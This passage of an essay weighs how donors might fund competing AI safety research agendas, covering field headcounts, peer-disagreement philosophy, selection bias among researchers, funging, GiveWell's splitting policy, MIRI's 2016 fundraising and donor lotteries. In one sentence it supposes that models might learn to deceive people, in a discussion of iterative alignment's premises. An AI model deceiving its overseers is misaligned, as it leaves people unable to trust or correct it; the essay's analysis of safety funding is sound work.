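A donor can add variety by funding a new agenda or another organisation that works on an existing one. A new agenda protects the field if the premises of the old one are false. Having several teams on the same agenda can protect the field against one team's mistakes, bad management or loss of funding, but not against false premises.

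They can do so only if their judgement is independent. Researchers may hesitate to criticise an agenda while its main sponsor pays their salaries. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies and nonprofits, rather than universities, increasingly do the work of making AI safe. A company can pursue many agendas, but its managers can drop them all at once, and they have a commercial interest in some of the results. An outside group working on the same agenda could continue the work if the company dropped it, or publish results unwelcome to the company.

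Research organisations also train people. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. A group that produces good supervisors may be worth funding even if its own agenda fails, provided they can use their skills elsewhere. But founding a new group can make the shortage worse for a while if the group hires its senior staff from existing organisations.

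Working culture can spread in a similar way. Cotton-Barratt thought MIRI encouraged a useful "security mindset", roughly the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. He was less convinced than MIRI that this was crucial, but he feared a much larger field would have too little of it. He expected groups to pass on their culture mainly by exchanging staff, so a few more people at MIRI might influence researchers who never worked on its agenda.

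The diminishing-returns calculation leaves out these benefits. If a second organisation on agenda A would otherwise do the same work as the first, giving it another $1M is worth 3.35 units. Its independence, training or culture would have to add at least 4.84 units to make it a better choice than B.

### How researchers are spread across agendas

An agenda's share of the field also matters to a donor who wants to know what is neglected. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Its author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Adding up the entries for active technical organisations gives the following distribution:

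| Category | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability (studying models' internal workings) | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations of AI systems | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
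| Theoretical research at ARC | 4 | 1% |
| Everything else | 37 | 6% |

The eight people in agent foundations work at three small organisations. MIRI had ten more before its team left in 2024. The table doesn't include those who continued independently.

The division is rough because each organisation is listed under only one category. All 40 researchers counted at Anthropic are listed under interpretability, though the company also has teams for control and alignment evaluations. The author estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader noticed how far the author had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%.

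A broader definition of safety research makes the spread look even more uneven. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 FTEs work, "in some sense", on iterative alignment alone. This work adjusts models by optimising their output, and most of the AI industry funds it. The review estimates 10 to 50 FTEs for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge or abilities from a model.

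According to Arb Research, the case for iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that AI will progress fairly smoothly and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. If those assumptions are false, the methods hundreds of researchers rely on may stop working at about the same time. This gives donors a reason to fund work that doesn't depend on those assumptions, though not a reason to prefer any particular alternative.

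In 2016, Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure that MIRI's approach was underrepresented. He was trying to offset a trend towards machine learning that he expected, and the 2025 counts suggest that it did happen. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a grantmaker's account of a gift to a research nonprofit, also reports that large AI safety funders have moved away from agent foundations and interpretability. But interpretability is the largest named category in the table, and two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire, employ more than half of the people in it. A subject isn't necessarily neglected when charitable funders leave it, but agent foundations has no comparable source of commercial money.

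Neither count covers spending, so the table is only a loose guide to where money is scarce. A subject with few people may still be expensive if they need a lot of computing power. Arb Research also says that its review mostly captures work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. Such a review is most likely to miss the ideas Salamon most wanted to protect, which their authors can't yet explain.

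### Neglected ideas and bad ones

An agenda may have little funding because few people have noticed it, or because informed people rejected it. The diminishing-returns calculation gives the same result in both cases unless the donor adjusts their credence in B.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-informed funder rejects 90% of agendas whose premises are wrong and 40% of those whose premises are right. One rejection should lower the donor's credence in B from 10% to about 4.7%. The next $1M for B is then worth 3.85 units, slightly more than the 3.35 for A. A second, independent rejection lowers the credence to 2.1% and the value to 1.76 units, so the donor should fund A. If the funders had no time to read the proposal, their rejections would not be evidence about its quality, and the credence should stay at 10%.

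Small errors in low credences matter a lot here. With A at 3.35 units, any unfunded agenda beats it if the donor thinks that agenda's premises are more than 3.3% likely to be right. There are many unfunded ideas, and a donor who gives every strange proposal the benefit of the doubt could spend the whole budget on bad ones.

Kitcher's examples include Joseph Priestley, who defended the mistaken phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had dropped it, and Alexander du Toit, who correctly defended continental drift when geophysicists seemed to have shown that it was impossible. Kitcher thought chemistry and geology both benefited from having a few people who wouldn't give up. These cases support keeping a doubted theory alive on a small scale, but a funder can't use them to tell which doubted theory to back with a large grant.

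The bacterial theory of ulcers would have been just as hard to judge in the 1940s. Radomski and colleagues describe earlier researchers who blamed the wrong bacteria and whose results others couldn't reproduce. One of them, Edward Rosenow, looked for the source of infection outside the stomach and recommended removing infected tissue such as teeth and tonsils. Meanwhile, surgeons were getting good results by cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid. Someone who funded the bacterial theory only because it was unpopular might have paid for more of Rosenow's work. Hardly anyone followed up a better lead, a small, inconclusive study in which Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients.

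## The case for giving weight to the researchers' own judgement

A donor who can't tell a neglected good idea from a bad one could ask the people who know the idea best. Agenda B's researchers have worked on it for years, have heard most of the objections and still believe in it. Their belief is some evidence that the agenda is better than it looks from outside, which a donor who considers only the arguments would miss. Cotton-Barratt gave this as an extra reason for supporting MIRI in 2016.

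### When equals disagree

Philosophers have mostly studied the simple case of two "epistemic peers", who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. He works out in his head that each person owes $43. A friend who has been right just as often gets $45, and neither is tired or unusually sure of the sum. Christensen thinks he should find the two answers about equally likely. He also thinks a weather forecaster who gives rain a 55% chance should lower that figure after hearing 45% from an equally good colleague with the same data. Philosophers call this kind of view conciliatory.

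Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view by asking what would follow if people could favour their own opinions. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. If you could be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, you would end up almost certain that you were the better judge, just from counting disagreements. Elga considers this absurd. On his view, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself, before thinking about the disputed question, of being right if you disagreed in these circumstances. You can still reject an answer that looks absurd. If you calculate your share of a bill as $28 and your friend says $280, you can keep your answer, because you would have expected in advance that such an absurd-looking figure would be your friend's mistake.

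Elga's rule also covers people who are better or worse judges than you. A donor following it rates B's researchers without considering the arguments about B, and so can't mark them down simply for believing in B. But most of the donor's problem is deciding how good a judge somebody is. Elga calls this a huge and difficult question and offers no method for answering it.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view, though he admits it seems obvious for horse races and for two thermometers with different readings. One of his objections is that it neglects the evidence both people started from. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%. One person reasons correctly and reaches 20%, while the other makes a mistake and reaches 80%. If they split the difference at 50%, the original evidence has no further influence, although it still favours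 a lower figure. Kelly also doubts that evidence always permits exactly one degree of confidence. If two people hold slightly different credences, and each accepts that the other's is reasonable, he sees no reason why either must move.

This gives some support to a donor who has judged the agenda correctly, but a donor who has misjudged it will usually feel just as sure. Kelly is also writing about equals, and somebody who has read two of B's papers does not know the agenda as well as somebody who has worked on it for five years.

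### Lewis's modesty and Yudkowsky's reply

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, goes further than most philosophers in arguing that, in nearly all cases, you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally good judge, and less than an expert's. If Adam gives a claim 80% and Beatrice, his peer, gives it 40%, an outsider who knew nothing else would settle on about 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same. Their estimates already reflect their reasons, so Adam would count his reasons twice if he then moved back towards 80%.

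When people object that experts are biased, Lewis asks why the critic would be more reliable. Amateurs may share the bias, and biased experts may still know enough to be right more often than amateurs. A drug company wants good results for its product, but it gets them more easily if the drug works. Lewis has also watched people with a reputation for being right against the consensus, and he thinks they do better than chance but are still wrong more often than not.

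Lewis's advice depends on who counts as an expert. Suppose the donor gives B 10%, ten researchers at B give it 60%, and each opinion counts equally. The average is 55%. If 30 outside specialists who know the subject give B 5%, the average falls to 18.5%. With 100 of them, it falls to 10%, the same as the donor's own estimate. Lewis accepts that deciding whom to count can be hard. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would probably have said that a vastly more powerful bomb was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. He suggests finding out whether either group changed its mind after talking to the other.

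Donors who are modest about their own judgement need not defer to the group asking for money. MIRI's researchers disagreed with most of the AI field, so a modest donor in 2016 could have deferred to the field and given MIRI nothing.

Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He had a stake in the question, because MIRI's research depended on people trusting their own reasoning against mainstream opinion. He accepts that ideal reasoners who start with the same assumptions could not knowingly go on disagreeing, but says they would reach agreement by using all the available evidence, including specific evidence about how well they reason. In his view, modest people discard most of that evidence and keep only the fact that they think their reasoning is good, which is also true of cranks. He compares this to dreaming. Many dreamers believe they are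 awake, so a person who relied only on the belief "I am awake" would have to take seriously the possibility of being asleep. Someone who is awake has better evidence than that, even if a dreamer can't use it.

Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. Anna Salamon once told him to find some volunteers and improvise a lesson on sunk costs (time or money already spent, which should not affect a decision). He instead spent about two months writing one with colleagues, and it failed. He had known her reasons and overruled them, so he concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. After that he hesitated to disagree with her once she had heard his case. Their reputations would have misled an outsider, because at the time he had the more impressive record in teaching people to reason.

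He also wrote that he would take modesty very seriously if he saw modest people outperform others. Critics pointed to forecasting tournaments, in which careful averages of many forecasts beat almost every individual. Some forecasters do reliably better than most, but that fits both positions, since Lewis would also give more weight to people with good records. Tournaments use questions that can soon be marked right or wrong, and alignment agendas have produced few of these, so a donor can seldom rate B's researchers by their forecasting records.

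Many philosophers reject conciliatory views of disagreement, so a consistent conciliator should apparently become less conciliatory. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) exempts the topic of disagreement from the rule. Lewis makes a similar exception and admits that it is inelegant. A donor can decide how far to trust one group without settling the general theory.

### Dewey's floor

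Because MIRI's researchers were optimistic about agent foundations, Dewey did not let his own credence in it fall below a certain level. He thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that their views were closer to the truth than his. He trusted them because of five years of conversations with them and their early writing about the alignment problem.

He also gave weight to AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm, but considered whether MIRI's unusual style had put them off. Something similar seemed to have happened in philosophy, where few professionals had taken up MIRI's decision theory even though he was pretty sure it was a significant advance. But a few philosophers who had studied that work seriously had told him it was significant, and he knew of no comparable support for agent foundations among AI researchers.

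If a donor gives B's researchers one-fifth of the weight and they say 60%, the donor's credence can't fall below 12%, even if the donor sees no merit in the agenda. This floor is below the 15% bar in the running example, but it can still determine which agenda gets funded when returns diminish. Suppose agenda A has already received $15M and the donor's credence in it is 24%. At the rate of decline in the previous section, its next $1M is worth about 5.4 units. The first $1M to any new group with equally confident researchers would be worth at least 12. A donor who gave every group this floor would therefore fund almost any group that was confident in its idea and had little money. Dewey's floor was more selective, because it depended on his knowledge of the people.

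### The calculation for both agendas

The same arithmetic seems at first to justify funding agenda B. The donor's own credence is 10%, and B's researchers say 60%. Giving the researchers' estimate one-fifth of the weight raises the donor's credence to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%. The next $1M is then worth 20 units, which is above the bar of 15.

But the bar is agenda A, and A has researchers too. If they are equally confident and the donor trusts them equally, A's credence also rises:

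| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's own credence | 15% | 10% |
| Researchers' credence | 60% | 60% |
| Weight on the researchers | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Resulting credence | 24% | 20% |
| Value of the next $1M | 24 units | 20 units |

B still loses, by 4 units instead of 5. Raising both weights narrows the gap further but never reverses it. A donor can easily miss this because they have heard only about the confidence of the group that just asked for money.

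B wins only if its researchers deserve more trust than A's, or if they are much more confident. If w is the weight on each group's researchers, B is better when:

w for B > 0.1 + 0.9 × (w for A)

If A's researchers get a weight of one-fifth, B's need at least 28%. If A's get half, B's need 55%. If both groups get one-fifth, B's researchers would have to give an estimate above 80%. A donor who took such estimates at face value would reward whichever group exaggerated most.

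The two groups' opinions of each other may be more useful. Suppose that, for each agenda, the donor gives one-fifth of the weight to the opinion of the group pursuing it, one-fifth to the other group's opinion, and three-fifths to the donor's own. If A's researchers give B 30% and B's researchers give A only 10%, B ends at 24% and A at 23%. A group's opinion of its rival can therefore change the decision. Because a group can gain by criticising its rival, the donor should take praise more seriously than criticism.

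Averaging is a rough method. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) shows that several obvious ways of making "equal weight" precise don't work. If the donor averages the log odds instead of the probabilities, with the same weights, B rises only to 15.8% and A to 21.3%. The order stays the same, but B barely passes the old bar.

Any average can also be badly wrong when people know different things. Lewis gives an example with two tossed coins that both landed heads. You have seen one coin and a friend has seen the other, so each of you puts the chance of two heads at 50%. The average is also 50%, but once you hear each other's estimates, you can both be certain of two heads, because either of you would have said zero after seeing tails. A donor should therefore ask researchers for their reasons first, and average their estimates only if they still disagree.

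### Selection and salaries

Lewis would ask why this donor's opinion counts four times as much as the opinions of people who know more. The best answer is that most of the researchers joined the group because they already found its ideas promising, so they were not a random sample of informed people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 qualified people look into agenda B, and that 10% of them will be convinced if it is sound and 5% if it is unsound. That makes 30 believers or 15. The group has ten posts and can fill them with believers either way, so a donor can learn almost nothing from its staff's confidence. The donor would learn much more from the other 290 people, especially from how many studied the agenda closely and were not persuaded.

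Lewis discusses a similar case. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who know the arguments about God best, are theists. He largely discounts the specialists' opinion, because people who already believe are more likely to choose the subject. He still gives theism a credence of about 10%, since some believers are very good thinkers.

Researchers' income also depends on the agenda, and someone who concludes that it is hopeless may lose a job, colleagues and years of work. The pressure to keep believing in it is probably stronger where there are few other employers. A machine learning researcher who loses faith in one approach can often move to another team, but Abram Demski's search for funding after MIRI cut its agent foundations team shows how few other options people in that field had. If agenda B is more isolated than A, this is a reason to put less weight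 on the judgement of B's researchers than on that of A's.

Some groups give evidence against this suspicion. MIRI publicly admitted failure in 2020, which is a reason to trust what its leaders say about their results, though not their choice of projects.

### Counting one opinion several times

If ten researchers learned an argument from the same founder, their agreement may be little more evidence than one researcher's opinion. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2018) notes that people don't always form their opinions independently, which makes it hard to say how much the number of people who hold a view should matter. The same problem arises when counting donors.

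Lewis shows how the error arises. Adam gives a claim 80%, and Beatrice and Charlie would each give it 40% on their own. The average of the three is about 53%. But Beatrice has already talked to Adam and moved to 60%. If Charlie averages 80%, 60% and his own 40%, he gets 60%, because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice.

The error grows when people speak in turn. A comment under *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight, in which each person combines their own observation with the average of earlier guesses. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. If each person after the first gives 80% of the weight to the average of earlier guesses, the first guess makes up about 67% of the group's average after ten people, compared with 10% if nobody defers. Similarly, if ten donors publicly support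 B one after another, their support may mostly reflect what the first one thought.

Lewis recommends that people state their own view in public but base their decisions on their all-things-considered view. He thought the effective altruism community did the opposite. Its members praised independent thinking, he wrote, but deferred heavily to a few "thought leaders". If everybody defers, nobody looks for the evidence that would show the leaders to be wrong. Deference has this drawback even for a donor who is right to defer.

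In his post, Cotton-Barratt kept his trust in MIRI's researchers separate from his own opinion of their agenda, so readers could use his assessment of the research without also adopting MIRI's assessment of itself.

### What a failed explanation tells a donor

Researchers sometimes ask for trust because they can't yet put their reasons into words. Cotton-Barratt ran into this problem over about three years of conversations with MIRI's researchers. When they couldn't explain an idea, he counted that as evidence against it, but gave it less weight than he otherwise would have, because they had eventually shown him how decision theory could matter.

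Both inferences can be right. Suppose a group fails to explain half of its sound ideas and 80% of its unsound ones. A donor who gives an idea a 20% chance of being sound should lower that to 13.5% after the group fails to explain it. If the group instead fails to explain 75% of its sound ideas, the donor should lower it only to 19%. A late success is evidence that the group explains its ideas poorly, so its other failures are weaker evidence against those ideas.

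A donor can take this reasoning too far, since it would mean that a group that never explains anything well never loses much credibility. One success is also weak evidence, because an idea that eventually made sense is easier to remember than those that never did, which may have been wrong or may still lack a good explanation. Even if a donor now sees how decision theory could matter, that doesn't show that it does.

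Some knowledge may spread only in person. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post had learned a lot about MIRI's thinking at one of its decision theory workshops and promised to write up one of the ideas. The commenter could describe it fairly easily at a party but got completely lost trying to write it down, and called much of what MIRI knew "folklore". Cotton-Barratt wanted MIRI to write down more of it and doubted that outsiders could.

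Lewis would test private insight by showing it to experts and seeing whether they change their minds. He describes a bet that a donor could adapt, in which the defender of an unusual view and a sceptic hire an expert to read the case for it. If the expert moves significantly towards the view, the sceptic pays the fee. Otherwise the defender does. The donor would get an independent opinion, and the research group would have a reason to write clearly. The bet works less well for ideas that take a year of conversation to convey.

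### Familiarity that comes only from joining

A donor who discounts the judgement of everyone who chose to join a group will be left mostly with the opinions of people who don't know its work well. In a small field, understanding an agenda deeply may require years of work on it, and few people do that without believing in it. This is a reason to doubt the researchers' confidence, but they are also the best informed about the work.

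Funders can look for people who know the research well but weren't drawn to it by believing in it already and aren't paid to do it. Paul Christiano, Open Philanthropy's most experienced advisor on these questions in 2016, was a partial example, though he had also worked with MIRI's researchers. New staff who arrived sceptical and changed their minds would be informative, as would people who arrived convinced and lost faith. Even people who know a research agenda equally well may disagree, as MIRI's staff did about their failing project in 2020.

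Former employees may be the easiest to find. If most of them left because they stopped believing in the agenda, the donor should give the remaining staff's judgement less than one-fifth of the weight. Others, like Demski, try to keep working on the agenda after losing their salaries. They probably believe in it sincerely, but they are also the people it attracted.

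## What a small donor's gift changes, and the case for delegating it

A donor who has decided how much to believe in agenda B still has to ask whether a gift would increase its funding. If a foundation also supports the group working on it, the foundation may give less because the donor gave, leaving the group's budget unchanged. In other circumstances, a large funder can increase the effect of a small gift.

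### How a large funder changes a $10,000 gift

Suppose B's group needs another $100,000 for next year, and a large funder will supply whatever is still missing in January. If a donor gives $10,000 in December, the funder pays only $90,000. The group gets $100,000 either way, and the funder has $10,000 left for its next-best grant. GiveWell calls this "funging". It can suit a donor who doubts B. If the funder's next choice is agenda A, which the donor prefers, the gift to B ends up paying for A.

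If the funder has promised a fixed $50,000 regardless of other donations, a $10,000 gift adds $10,000 to the group's budget. If the funder matches donations, the gift adds $20,000. A funder that always pays half of the budget has the same effect as matching, because it gives another $10,000 for each $10,000 from other people.

The funder may also decline because nobody has time to investigate. Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, wrote in GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations for giving season 2016* that his own money would probably go furthest at small groups passed over for this reason. A gift to such a group adds its full amount to the group's budget. The same is true if the funder studied the research and thought it poor, but then the refusal is evidence against the agenda.

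In the running example, $10,000 does 0.15 units of good through A and 0.10 through B. Suppose the donor thinks the large funder's next-best grant does 5 units per $1M, or 0.05 units per $10,000:

| What the large funder does | Extra money for B | Change in the funder's money for other grants | Value of the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills whatever gap remains | $0 | +$10,000 | 0.05 units |
| Gives a fixed sum | $10,000 | None | 0.10 units |
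| Matches the gift | $20,000 | −$10,000 | 0.15 units |
| Declines for lack of time | $10,000 | None | 0.10 units |

Matching makes B equal to A here only because the donor has a low opinion of the funder's other grants. If the donor valued those grants at 8 units per $1M, the matched gift would be worth 0.12 units. Matching money would normally have paid for something else, though donors can easily think of it as free.

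### How GiveWell tried to share the cost

Donors who know about each other have a reason to hide their plans. In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. Whoever learns the other's plan first can keep their own money, so both wait. GiveWell thought they should tell each other the truth and each pay half.

GiveWell tried something similar in 2014 with a donor who planned to give $1M to a deworming charity and thought the charity could use more money than GiveWell estimated. The charity would have raised a total of about $6.3M if GiveWell had made full use of what the donor told it, and about $7.3M if the donor had kept quiet. GiveWell set the target at $6.8M, so the $1M gift added about $500,000. At that rate, a $10,000 gift adds $5,000.

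A year later GiveWell had to advise Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, on how much to leave for the many individual donors it couldn't negotiate with. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) considers three policies. If Good Ventures filled every gap, individuals would have less and less reason to give, since their gifts would only save it money. If it matched their gifts, their choices would determine how much it gave and to whom. GiveWell chose "splitting", in which Good Ventures paid for the most valuable opportunities in full and aimed to cover about half of the good ones overall. Open Philanthropy (2016) discussed the policy with the economist S. Nageeb Ali, who hadn't come across it before but considered it defensible.

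Critics disliked the idea of a rich foundation holding back. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, was troubled that this seemed to require donors to be guarded and give no more than their fair share. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors* doubts that 50% was the right share. It quotes Karnofsky's response to the objection that a foundation of that size should probably pay more than 80%. He expected individual giving to grow, but by less if Good Ventures fully funded the top charities.

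Shulman (2016) points out in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* that splitting can also turn into funging over time. Suppose a funder pays half of a gap every year and the unfilled part carries over. A $10,000 gift this year makes next year's gap $10,000 smaller, so the funder pays $5,000 less that year and $2,500 less the year after. The group still benefits from getting the money early, but most of the gift eventually becomes a saving for the funder.

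Good Ventures stopped using the 50% rule for GiveWell's charities in 2016, though Karnofsky still preferred splitting for the hardest coordination problems. Small donors can't count on a funder to keep its policy from year to year.

### MIRI's other donors in 2016

MIRI soon had reason to worry about this. Soares had expected it to raise between $1.6M and $2M in 2016 on top of Open Philanthropy's $500,000. But four days before MIRI's autumn fundraiser ended, donors had given only about $384,000, which Soares thought was perhaps 35 to 60% of what he would have expected based on earlier fundraisers. MIRI had received about $1.02M so far that year from everyone except Open Philanthropy.

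He could think of many possible reasons. He said he would be concerned if donors were leaving MIRI's funding to Open Philanthropy, or believed that Open Philanthropy wanted like-minded people to scale back their donations. Gregory Lewis, who was arguing with him about the quality of MIRI's research, suggested that the published review had made donors less enthusiastic.

The final figures were better. MIRI raised $589,248 from 251 donors, making this its second-biggest fundraiser, and by late December other gifts had covered the remaining $160,000 of its $750,000 target. The comparison with earlier years was also slightly unfair, because MIRI ran two fundraisers in 2015 and only one in 2016.

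Adding the later gifts to Soares's figure gives about $1.39M from outside Open Philanthropy, roughly $0.2M below the bottom of the range he had expected. If the grant caused that whole shortfall, it displaced about 43 cents of other giving per dollar. But the figures don't show how much of the shortfall was due to the money, to the doubts published with it, or to donors' unrelated reasons for giving less.

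In Open Philanthropy's staff suggestions for individual donors that year, Daniel Dewey called MIRI a reasonably strong option. He disagreed with its judgement about research, but he thought it was unusually good at concentrating on whatever it believed would be most effective, and that no other organisation was so fully focused on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Because he was so uncertain about MIRI, he wanted individuals to judge for themselves and advised them not to treat Open Philanthropy's grant as decisive evidence. His colleague Nick Beckstead recommended MIRI over Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute because he thought MIRI had a larger funding gap.

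Since Open Philanthropy expected to renew its grant at the same level, a donor in December 2016 could reasonably expect a $10,000 gift to add about $10,000 to MIRI's budget for the next year. No one could predict the effect on its budget in later years.

### What the factor of 5 to 20 means

Cotton-Barratt estimates that someone who thinks an hour of work would do as much good at MIRI as at a safety group tied to mainstream machine learning should think a dollar does 5 to 20 times as much good at MIRI.

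If agenda A in the running example is the one with plenty of money, a factor of 5 cuts the value of its next $1M from 15 units to 3, and a factor of 20 cuts it to 0.75. Agenda B, at 10 units, is then far ahead, and a donor could fund it with a credence as low as 3% in the first case or 0.75% in the second. A factor of only 1.5 would make the two agendas equal, so Cotton-Barratt could have been right about where to give even if his number was badly wrong.

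The advantage lasts only while the group is short of money. MIRI said that raising more than $1.25M in the fundraiser would have little effect on its 2017 plans, and one large grant could have quickly closed the gap. *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2016) pointed readers to Cotton-Barratt's essay when MIRI had covered half of the $160,000 shortfall. Someone who read the essay a few weeks later should have used a smaller factor.

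At least one other donor found the argument persuasive. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA staff donation decisions 2016*, Tara Mac Aulay had split her 2015 donations equally between MIRI and two other charities. After talking to Cotton-Barratt, she gave almost everything to MIRI. She had low confidence in its approach, but she thought that was a reasonable attitude to any research agenda, and MIRI's need seemed more urgent.

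### Letting somebody else choose

To estimate what a gift will change, a donor has to know what the group, its other supporters and any large funder plan to do. Finding out can take more time than $10,000 justifies. In 2016, Beckstead advised donors to give directly if they already knew where to give and more thought wouldn't change their minds. Otherwise, he suggested handing the money to someone likely to decide better, or entering a donor lottery if they didn't know whom to trust.

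A pooled fund combines many people's donations and lets a few managers make the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) reports that the fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, paid $415,697 to 13 recipients in one round, an average of about $32,000 each. The fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists a grant of $4,455 to support work on the medium-term impacts of AI, a need so small that few donors would hear about it.

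The same list includes $100,000 for a mathematical theory of alignment by Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on infra-Bayesianism MIRI had highlighted that year. A donor who doubted MIRI's mathematics and gave to the fund instead could therefore have funded similar research. Delegating makes sense only if the donor would rather rely on the manager's beliefs about an agenda than on their own.

A regrantor is someone who receives a budget from a funder and makes grants using their own judgement. Small donors can arrange this informally. In 2016 Karnofsky was leaning towards giving his own donation to a knowledgeable person who shared his values but thought differently enough to notice opportunities he would miss. He thought this was better than a lottery for donors who had such a person in mind. Bollard told his colleagues about small groups he had no time to investigate, and they then began looking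 into whether a regrantor could fund those groups.

Delegation also leaves fewer people making the decisions. Beckstead ran a pooled fund with an anonymous donor, who supplied most of the money, and invited others to contribute. But he was also recommending grants for Open Philanthropy in the same areas, so anyone who gave to his fund for a second opinion would have got much the same one. One influential person's doubts about a group may then lead every funder to reject it, even though the funders appear independent. Before giving, a donor could ask the delegate to name a recent grant that the large funders would not have made.

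### Donor lotteries

Shulman's blog post *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016) starts with a donor who has $1,000 but whose best option needs at least $100,000. Another donor is giving $500,000 to a charity that can use almost any amount. The small donor gives the $1,000 to that charity. In return, the large donor uses a random number to decide whether to send $100,000 to the small donor's choice. A 1% chance would make the exchange fair.

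Several small donors can pool their money and draw lots for who directs it. A donor who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 5% chance of directing all of it, so on average still directs $5,000. The donor has a 95% chance of losing control of that $5,000 and a 5% chance of gaining control of $95,000 of other people's money. The expected loss and gain are both $4,750, so it usually doesn't matter whether the other entrants would choose bad charities.

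A donor lottery helps the donor by making research worth doing if they win. Suppose 100 hours of work, which the donor values at $50 an hour, would let the money do 20% more good. With $5,000 to give, the donor would spend $5,000 worth of time to gain $1,000 worth of good. A lottery winner with $100,000 to give would spend the same time to gain $20,000 worth. Only the winner does the work, so an entrant with a 5% chance of winning would spend five hours on average. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* adds that a winner can give to organisations that accept only large donations.

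Timothy Telleen-Lawton of GiveWell entered the first lottery for this reason, with $5,050 towards a planned pot of $100,000. According to Christiano's *Donor lottery details* (2017), 18 people contributed $45,650, and the organisers reduced the pot to that sum so that one contributor was certain to win. This raised Telleen-Lawton's chance to 11%, and he won. At least nine months after the draw, he announced $21,000 for the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, to pay one staff member for a year. He hadn't yet allocated the rest.

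None of that $21,000 went to an AI safety research group, although another entrant, Helen Toner, had named MIRI as one of the places she would consider if she won. Telleen-Lawton interviewed the Czech group's leaders and published a recording, which is more checking than most people would do for a $5,000 gift. But he had come across the group through his work, while teaching at two workshops it hosted, so he might have found the opportunity without winning.

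The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the next lottery, with Paul Christiano guaranteeing a pot of $100,000. The winner explained how he chose in *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018). He wrote it mainly for other donors, because several of the organisations he supported still had substantial funding gaps. If such a report is good, donors who never entered the lottery can use it too. One reader praised the work but worried that it would lead people to expect every winner to behave like an institution. Winners might then feel unable to back an odd project because of a hunch or private knowledge. The freedom to do that may be the main attraction of a lottery for a doubted research agenda.

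Lotteries have since grown, and the EA Forum's *Donor lotteries* records one in 2021 whose winner directed $500,000. Shulman thought most small donors should aim for pots of $50,000 to $500,000, because larger ones would lose variety and local knowledge. He also warned that a lottery can hurt a small organisation, since a group with a $50,000 budget would much rather have a certain $10,000 than a 10% chance of $100,000. Some winners may also lack the time to research charities, and people who never win get no practice at choosing them.

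Shulman also suggested replacing the random number with a bet, so that people who predict well direct more of the money. He had already made such a bet with Lewis, who criticised MIRI in the 2016 discussion. They staked $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would be more favourable. Shulman won, and the money was to go to a charity of his choice.

### Partial gifts, restricted gifts and swaps

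A donor who doesn't want to delegate can give B a small part of the money. If each dollar does the same good as the last, splitting $10,000 equally between A and B is worth 0.125 units, less than giving it all to A. But some benefits of a gift hardly depend on its size. Alexander Berger gave 5% of his 2016 donations to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people, partly so that he could keep calling himself a supporter when he discussed the charity. Giving $500 to B does only 0.0025 units less good than giving it to A, and could be enough to start a conversation with B's researchers or show other people that the group has public support.

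A donor can restrict a gift to one project at a group whose other work they doubt, but whether the restriction works depends on the group's budget. Suppose a project costs $100,000, and the group has $60,000 in restricted donations for it and plans to cover the other $40,000 from unrestricted funds. A new restricted gift of $10,000 lets the group move $10,000 of unrestricted funds to other work. The project still gets $100,000, and the donor has in effect paid for the work they wanted to avoid. Further restricted gifts have to expand the project only after they have replaced all $40,000.

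AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting and strategy, was less exposed to this problem. MIRI housed it but paid for it from a separate pool of earmarked money. Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $100,000 over two years through MIRI, renewing support it had first given in December 2016. If MIRI would not otherwise have spent its own money on the project, the grant freed no money for MIRI's other work. A donor considering a restricted gift should therefore ask how much unrestricted money the project would receive without the gift.

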